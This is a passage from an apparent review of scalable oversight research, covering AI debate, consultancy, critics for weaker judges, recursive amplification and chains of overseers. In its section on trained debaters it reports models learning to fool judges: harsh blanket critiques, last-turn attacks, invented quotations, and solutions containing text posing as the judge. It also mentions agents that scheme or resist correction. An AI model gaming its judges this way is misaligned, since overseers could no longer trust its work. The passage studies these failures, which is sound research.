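Khan and colleagues also tested whether the truth keeps its advantage when debaters improve. They had models write several versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. As debaters became more persuasive, defending the right answer became a greater advantage and judges became more accurate. The trend was the opposite for consultants. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 46% of the judges' errors came after the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters should miss less, which may explain why judges in Khan and colleagues' study became more accurate as debaters improved. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, however, debate did no better than consultancy.

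None of these models had been trained to win debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to do so in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again on hidden stories, and judge accuracy again rose with the debaters' skill. They also trained a better-calibrated judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael explains that an earlier model judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it needs to.

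When a judge can't see the story being debated, the debaters can supply the missing information by quoting it. If one misdescribes the plot, the other can quote the sentence that shows the error. Quotation doesn't solve the problem when the judge lacks skill rather than information. Someone who misunderstands relative risk can misread a medical study even with the full text in front of them. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested model judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found that debate gave little or no benefit over letting the judge answer directly.

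### Checking an AI system that is usually right

Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge can do no better than chance by always believing it. A real system would mostly give the answer it considers right. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. If it is right on 75% of the questions, a judge who always agrees with it is also right on 75%, so an oversight method is useful only if it makes the judge more accurate than that.

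Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked for simple methods that help people judge a model's answers accurately. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done better than the model simply by answering what they knew and copying it on everything else.

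That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, for a score of 55%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. A person who copies the model whenever they are unsure scores

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 82\%$$

without having evaluated a single argument. The advantage disappears once the model also knows everything the person knows.

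Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that few participants could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions and could then ask a language model about them. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half the participants first read arguments that a model had written for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate.

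People were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which is significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by copying its answers. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. An exploratory analysis found a significant benefit on the questions the model got wrong. Reading both arguments seems to have made people more sceptical, since talking to the model roughly tripled the odds they gave its answer, compared with a fivefold increase for those who hadn't read both.

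The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was right most of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of research online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Ten people who did the research with no AI help scored 73%.

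When GPT-4 was wrong, researching the question online made people more confident in its answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. It also happened in a group that was offered a $15 bonus per correct answer on most, but not all, of the questions. Alternatively, the material people found online may have been misleading on these questions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing some participants the opposite answer before they did the same research.

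Confirmation bias would also be a problem for debate, because judges often know or can guess which side the AI system would take if asked directly. Someone who has to judge whether a very capable system is safe may start out inclined to believe it. Recchia and colleagues didn't train their models to persuade anyone, so these results probably understate how much a model could mislead a judge.

### A critic for a weaker model

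*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate as a source of training rewards. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic argues that the solution is right or wrong, and a weaker model, the judge, then decides which it is. The judge sees the whole problem but often can't solve it. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution with no critic present.

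The table's last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +7 or +14 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14 points |
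| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +16 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1 point (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | none |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less with a critic than without one. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and it mostly summarized the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish the rule, but developers could easily test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

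Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. A second consultant didn't help either in the two programming pairs where the researchers tried it, so the benefit in those pairs probably came from independent criticism rather than extra text.

The critic in this experiment was free to agree with the proposer. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about this work, the researchers agreed with a reader that their version of debate isn't adversarial. No model had to defend a falsehood against a truthful opponent, and none had been trained to win. A weak judge clearly can benefit from a better checker, but debate needs a harder condition to hold, which is that the truth persuades judges more often than falsehood does when both sides are trained to win.

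### People and models as judges of the same topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used debates in which one side always had to defend a false claim. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to persuade but given no special training, argued for three turns each.

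The researchers asked judges for their opinion before and after the debate, and chose the human judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. The table shows the share of correct judgments. The models in the table were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
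| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate, and it could easily confuse them.

To imitate a mistaken judge, the researchers also told some models to hold a false view of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 4% to 20% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when Claude Sonnet 4 was. The researchers told these judges both to argue from the assigned view and to abandon it if the debate gave good enough reasons, so the results may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions more than how it changes its mind.

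The result for people is encouraging but less certain than it looks. Judges in the debate group happened to start below 50%, so guessing again at random would have moved them up towards 50%. The consultancy group started at 51% and ended at 49%. The difference between the final figures, 58% for debate and 49% for consultancy, could easily be chance with groups of about 90 and 80 people. Domain experts also hadn't checked the claims that the researchers counted as true.

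### Debaters trained to win

A debater instructed to be persuasive uses the persuasive techniques it already has. Through training, it can learn new ones, including tricks that work only on one judge. So far, researchers have studied this with model judges, on problems with known answers.

In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a much weaker model as the judge. The proposer's solutions improved more in accuracy than when it trained alone against the same judge. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In a longer format, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The results come from a single training run per method, and the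 researchers treat them as preliminary.

In a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker, unchanging Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, it also saw a critique written by a copy of the same model. That copy earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

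Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly their initial reliability for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers.

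Some of that stability may reflect slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on the critic. The higher peak is harder to explain that way, but the difference is only two points.

Debate worked here only because the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions, which also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error at length. With an even weaker judge, the critic learned to bluff and to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable again.

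They also trained a critic using the right answers. It learned to identify wrong solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. So a critic can identify a wrong solution and still be unable to convince the judge, which the assumption about truth's advantage rules out.

It is also unclear how much a more skilled critic helps. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by having models write many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding an ordinary critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a modest effect.

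### Modelling the judge

The UK AI Security Institute listed the weaknesses of human judges among its 2025 research priorities for cognitive science, and suggested that several judges might do better than one. In 2026 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued that varied juries might protect debate from judges' systematic errors. They asked whether confident jurors should get more weight, how different jurors need to be, whether they should discuss the case, and whether juries should include both people and models.

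In the experiment on ten discoveries, human judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best results of any method, 65%. Discussion after the debate did not make human judges more accurate, and panels that mixed people with models did no better than people alone. When a panel consisted of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, but on panels of different models, such a judge was more likely to give up a wrong answer.

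Researchers could learn more from such experiments by separating a judge's ability to tell true from false claims from the judge's general readiness to believe. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, does this with two numbers. Suppose an argument leaves the judge with an impression of strength that varies normally with standard deviation 1, around an average of $d'$ for true claims and 0 for false ones. The judge accepts a claim if the impression exceeds a threshold $c$. If $H$ is the share of true claims accepted and $F$ the share of false ones, then

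$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a judge accepts 84% of right solutions and 16% of wrong ones, so that $d' = 2$. After the critic has trained for a while, the judge accepts only 50% of the right solutions. If the judge now accepts 2% of the wrong ones, $d'$ is still about 2, and the critic has only made the judge less willing to accept any solution. The developer can correct for this by requiring less confidence before counting a solution as accepted. If the judge still accepts 16% of the wrong ones, $d'$ has fallen to 1. The judge has become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and changing the threshold won't fix that. Either change could explain the rise in rejections that Wells and colleagues observed.

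A shared misconception makes false claims of one kind seem stronger than true ones, which gives a negative $d'$ for that kind of claim in this model. A single $d'$ for all questions would hide this, so researchers would have to estimate it separately for each kind of question and for debaters at each level of skill. Confirmation bias would shift the threshold in favour of whichever answer the judge expects the AI system to give.

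### An experiment with trained debaters and human judges

The proofs about debate assume that people correctly answer the questions skilled debaters put to them, or at least make few enough errors that a stable argument still holds. No experiment has yet measured directly whether they do. Studies with human judges have used human debaters or models that were instructed to debate but not trained to win, while studies that trained debaters to win have used model judges.

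A direct test would train debaters against a model that imitates human verdicts and save copies at several stages. People would judge debates between the copies from each stage. They would see everything the debaters see, so that the debaters' advantage was in skill rather than information, and the researchers would know the right answers from long expert work or from results published later. The debaters would choose some of the false claims themselves, because an assigned falsehood may be much easier to refute than one they picked for its appeal. Some questions should also involve common misconceptions, such as misunderstandings of relative risk.

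The main result would be how often the truth wins on each kind of question as the debaters improve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, researchers would need about 350 independent debates at each stage for each kind of question. The baseline would be a consultant trained equally hard to persuade and free to choose its answer. The researchers should also ask experts to check the final claim in each debate, which decided the verdict. On subjects where experts can find the answer, this would show how often judges are wrong on the questions debaters steer them towards, which is the error rate the proofs depend on.

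## Recursive oversight: splitting hard judgments into easier ones

In most debate protocols, a person judges only the point that the two AI systems end up disputing. In recursive oversight, people and AI assistants instead work through all the parts of a hard task, and developers use the combined result to train a better assistant. Nobody has to judge the whole task alone, but mistakes in the parts can carry over into the combined result and then into the next assistant.

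### Training each assistant with the help of the last

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out iterated amplification for an assistant that answers questions.

1. A person takes a question and thinks of subquestions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current assistant answer the subquestions, and the person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
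3. Developers train the assistant to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved assistant and harder questions.

At first the assistant answers at random, so it can learn to answer only questions that people can already answer. People can then use its answers to solve slightly harder questions, which the assistant learns to answer too. If all goes well, it ends up approximating the conclusions of an exponentially large team of people. To save labour, a second model learns to imitate how people split questions and combine answers, then generates the training data in their place.

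Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. A person might ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Assistants could split the question about usefulness into smaller questions about particular routes and groups of passengers. The alternative is to build the system and wait ten years to see how well it works.

Recursive reward modelling trains each new system with help from the one before. In the version that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge alone. The assistant then helps people evaluate the next system's outputs, and a reward model learns from those evaluations. To train a system that writes novels, for instance, people could use an assistant that summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and tracks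 how the characters develop.

### What the split has to achieve

Both methods need parts that people can judge more reliably than the whole. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They note that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be as hard as finding it. They expect evaluation to be easier again if the system also has to explain its answer, but people must then be able to tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one.

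Christiano and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a person working with several copies of the assistant does better than one copy alone. Even a 10% improvement gives the assistant something to learn. But the only standard for "better" is implicit in how people combine the copies' answers, so if they combine them badly, the assistant learns to do the same.

Leike and colleagues warn that the parts must also cover the whole task, because training can push an unevaluated aspect in an arbitrary direction. Suppose someone who misunderstands relative risk judges a medical summary by checking each number against the study. Every number matches, but the summary still misleads this person because nobody asked how large the risk was to begin with. Splitting the task corrects a misconception only if someone thinks to ask the question that exposes it. Leike and colleagues suggest that one assistant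 could propose a split and another could point out what it leaves out. This would help with omissions that the second assistant can recognize.

Finally, errors must not grow from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by one assistant lead to larger mistakes in training its successor. They argue that if the errors stay within bounds and each round of training works, we could show that every assistant in the series is aligned, using an argument like mathematical induction.

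### How a 1% error rate spreads

Splitting a task in two, then splitting each half, and so on for ten levels gives 1,024 small questions, called leaves. Suppose the conclusion is right only if every leaf is right, and a person gets each leaf wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the conclusion is right is

$$0.99^{1024} \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 1 in 29,500. Asking several people about each leaf and taking the majority helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. The table shows the chance that all 1,024 majorities are right.

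| People asked per leaf | Independent mistakes | A tenth of mistakes shared by everyone | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 74% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 99% | 36% | 0.003% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 36% | 0.003% |

In the third column, everyone makes the same mistake on one leaf in a thousand. A tree with 1,024 leaves contains about one such leaf on average, so asking more people can't raise the chance of a correct conclusion above 36%. This tree is a worst case because a single wrong leaf makes the conclusion wrong, whereas the stable arguments that debate relies on can tolerate a few wrong leaves.

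Errors also grew with depth in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, though only slightly. They trained assistants on five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The assistants learned almost as quickly as models trained on the right answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, whereas those models needed tens of millions of solved examples.

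At each level, the program and its assistants together were slightly less accurate than the assistant had been one level down, because several of the assistant's answers had to be right at once. The assistant at the new level was less accurate still, because it was learning to imitate their combined answers.

The way the program split questions may have helped keep these losses small. It returned a question mark when it received inconsistent or inconclusive answers. For shortest paths, it compared two suggestions for the next point, discarded any that weren't directly connected to the current one, and otherwise kept the one that seemed closer. It could therefore reject a wrong suggestion in favor of a better one. People may not find such convenient checks for real tasks, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks.

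### Amplifying reliability

Combining many decisions can make an assistant more capable but less reliable. Christiano calls the problem of reducing its failure rate again reliability amplification. Suppose each new assistant relies on ten decisions by the previous one and fails if any of them fails. The simplest remedy is to make each decision three times and take the majority. If a single attempt fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the majority fails with probability

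$$3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3.$$

| Starting failure rate | Attempts per decision | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 3 | 7% | 13% | 39% |

With three attempts, the failure rate shrinks only if it starts below about 3.5%. Above that, combining ten decisions adds more errors than voting removes, so the method needs an assistant that is already quite reliable.

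Majority voting works only if failures vary between attempts at the same question. It is also harder to apply to long outputs, since three independently written plans for a transit system will rarely match.

Christiano treats questions that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, called security amplification. The goal is to make such questions much harder to find with each round. Christiano thinks people are secure enough to start the process, because inputs that make them fail are relatively hard to find. That may be true of the serious failures Christiano has in mind, such as an assistant starting to resist correction. It is much less plausible for ordinary misconceptions, such as those about relative risk, because anyone can write a question that triggers them.

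### Judging one step without the rest

The research organization Ought tested whether people can judge a part of an argument without seeing the whole, an approach called factored evaluation. Ought (2020) created short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review.

When the evaluation used only the main claim, without a supporting argument, it did no better than chance. With one or two levels of argument, it beat chance across a range of settings, because people noticed implausible steps in some arguments for false claims. But according to a summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

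People can be fairly good at judging the steps of an argument and still judge the whole argument poorly. Suppose an argument has seven steps, and people object to 20% of sound steps and 60% of faulty ones. If one objection is enough to reject an argument, they will reject 79% of sound arguments and 90% of those with one faulty step. If it takes two, they will reject 42% and 58%. Either way, the verdict is weak evidence of whether the argument is sound.

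### Which kinds of help make people more accurate

An assistant can also help a person who sees the whole task. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. But critiques don't guarantee better verdicts, because they can also persuade people to reject good work. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported gains from assistance the same year, though a reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggested that these may have come partly from people copying the model.

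In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of help on the same task. They built an AI system that splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. On 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, the system was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

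The researchers then gave nine groups of people different parts of the system's output, while a tenth group worked unaided. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the only help that significantly improved accuracy was showing people the search results and selected quotations without the system's reasoning or verdict. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the unaided group. Their accuracy improved where the system's hidden verdict was right and did not fall where it was wrong.

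People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the system was right, reaching about 85% accuracy. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better. Another group saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. These outputs neither helped nor misled them, perhaps because they ignored them.

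These results favour assistants that take over part of the work, such as finding evidence, and leave the judgment to the person. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review that reached a similar conclusion about human-AI teams. In a later round, however, the same pool of raters had become more accurate without help, up from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than unaided raters.

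The study's best accuracy was 91.3%, reached when people with evidence decided the uncertain sentences. The comparison figure of 89.3% came from unaided ratings collected earlier, when the raters had less experience, so practice may also explain some of the improvement. The answers treated as correct came from human raters, who may share some of the participants' misconceptions.

### Several small checks or one large one

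*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when a person who makes mistakes can still review an AI system's claim reliably. The person carries out a series of checks and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so it passes each one with probability at most

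$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

After $n$ such checks, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. A true claim can also fail if the AI system doesn't supply what the check needs. If the system supplies it with probability at least $a$ each time, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least $(ac)^n$. Each extra check lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but also lowers the guaranteed probability of accepting a true one.

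Suppose an AI system claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, and a person has to check the result. We want the person to accept a wrong result at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. The person could redo the whole multiplication or use a shortcut by the mathematician Freivalds, which is to multiply the original tables and the claimed result by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the outcomes. Each such check exposes a wrong result at least half the time.

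| Review | Chance of carrying out each check correctly | Wrong result accepted | Right result accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the multiplication once | 93.8% | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Use the shortcut five times | 99.1% | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

The full multiplication would expose every wrong result if people never made mistakes, but it misses the 5% target because it is hard to do correctly. Five easy checks take the same total effort and meet both targets. No other number of easy checks would meet both in this example. Four could let through 6.25% of wrong results even if the person made no mistakes, and with six the guarantee for right results would fall below 90%.

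The advantage depends on the figures in the second column, which the researchers chose for illustration. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would also meet both targets, with bounds of 3.4% and 96.6%. Nobody has measured how reliably people do such checks.

Small checks are less useful if each covers only a tiny part of the claim. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements and breaks one of them. A randomly chosen requirement has a 1% chance of being the broken one. If the person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to reach the 5% target. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule then falls to practically zero, because the person could mistakenly reject it at any check.

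These guarantees don't require independent errors, but $c$ has to hold for every check, not just on average. Someone who always misjudges claims about relative risk has $c = 0$ on those checks, so passing them provides no evidence.

In simulations, language models played both roles, though the reviewer chose its own questions instead of following prescribed checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about graduate-level science problems, it accepted unchanged 67% of the initial answers that were right and 15% of those that were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair, with Gemini 3.1 Pro questioning GPT-5.5, could still tell them apart on the harder set, accepting 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims, and asking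 about them piece by piece doesn't provide that knowledge.

### Chains of overseers

Recursive oversight is supposed to work even when the system under review is more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how large a capability gap debate can bridge. Language models argued for opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and another model judged the debate. Oversight succeeded if the judge chose the right answer.

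The researchers measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models responded better. A model rated 400 points higher than another should win about ten votes in eleven. Higher-rated judges were better at picking the right answer, but higher-rated debaters were no better at misleading them. The pattern was similar on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, higher-rated judges were hardly any better either.

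From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseen system is 400 points ahead, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the ratings of the models in the experiment spanned only 274 points. The models were also from early 2025 or before, and researchers instructed them to mislead the judge but did not train them to do so.

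An obvious response is to divide a large gap into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. If every step has to succeed and $p_j$ is the chance of success at step $j$, the whole chain succeeds with probability

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

Splitting a step that has a 51.7% chance of success into two smaller ones helps only if each succeeds more than 72% of the time. Seven steps at 90% each would all succeed only 48% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculate that for debate, the best number of steps increases with the gap, because more capable models are more skilled as judges but not as debaters. But their calculation counts one correct verdict as a successful step. Making a model trustworthy enough to oversee its successor would take many correct verdicts, and the training based on them would also have to work.

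Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps fail independently. If steps share causes of failure, the chain can be more likely to succeed than the product suggests, although majority votes become less useful. If one flaw makes all seven steps fail together 10% of the time, and every step succeeds otherwise, the chain succeeds 90% of the time instead of 48%.

Dependence is more serious when one failure causes the next. In the plan that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines, each generation of AI agents helps gather evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and the successor then joins the research workforce. If people wrongly conclude that an agent is safe, that agent will help assess the next one. According to the paper, developers would therefore have to estimate both whether the next agent is scheming and whether people can check that agent's research well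 enough to assess the generation after it.

In most sciences, later work can correct such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. The paper argues that alignment research can't rely on later correction, because a misaligned agent could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovered the mistake.
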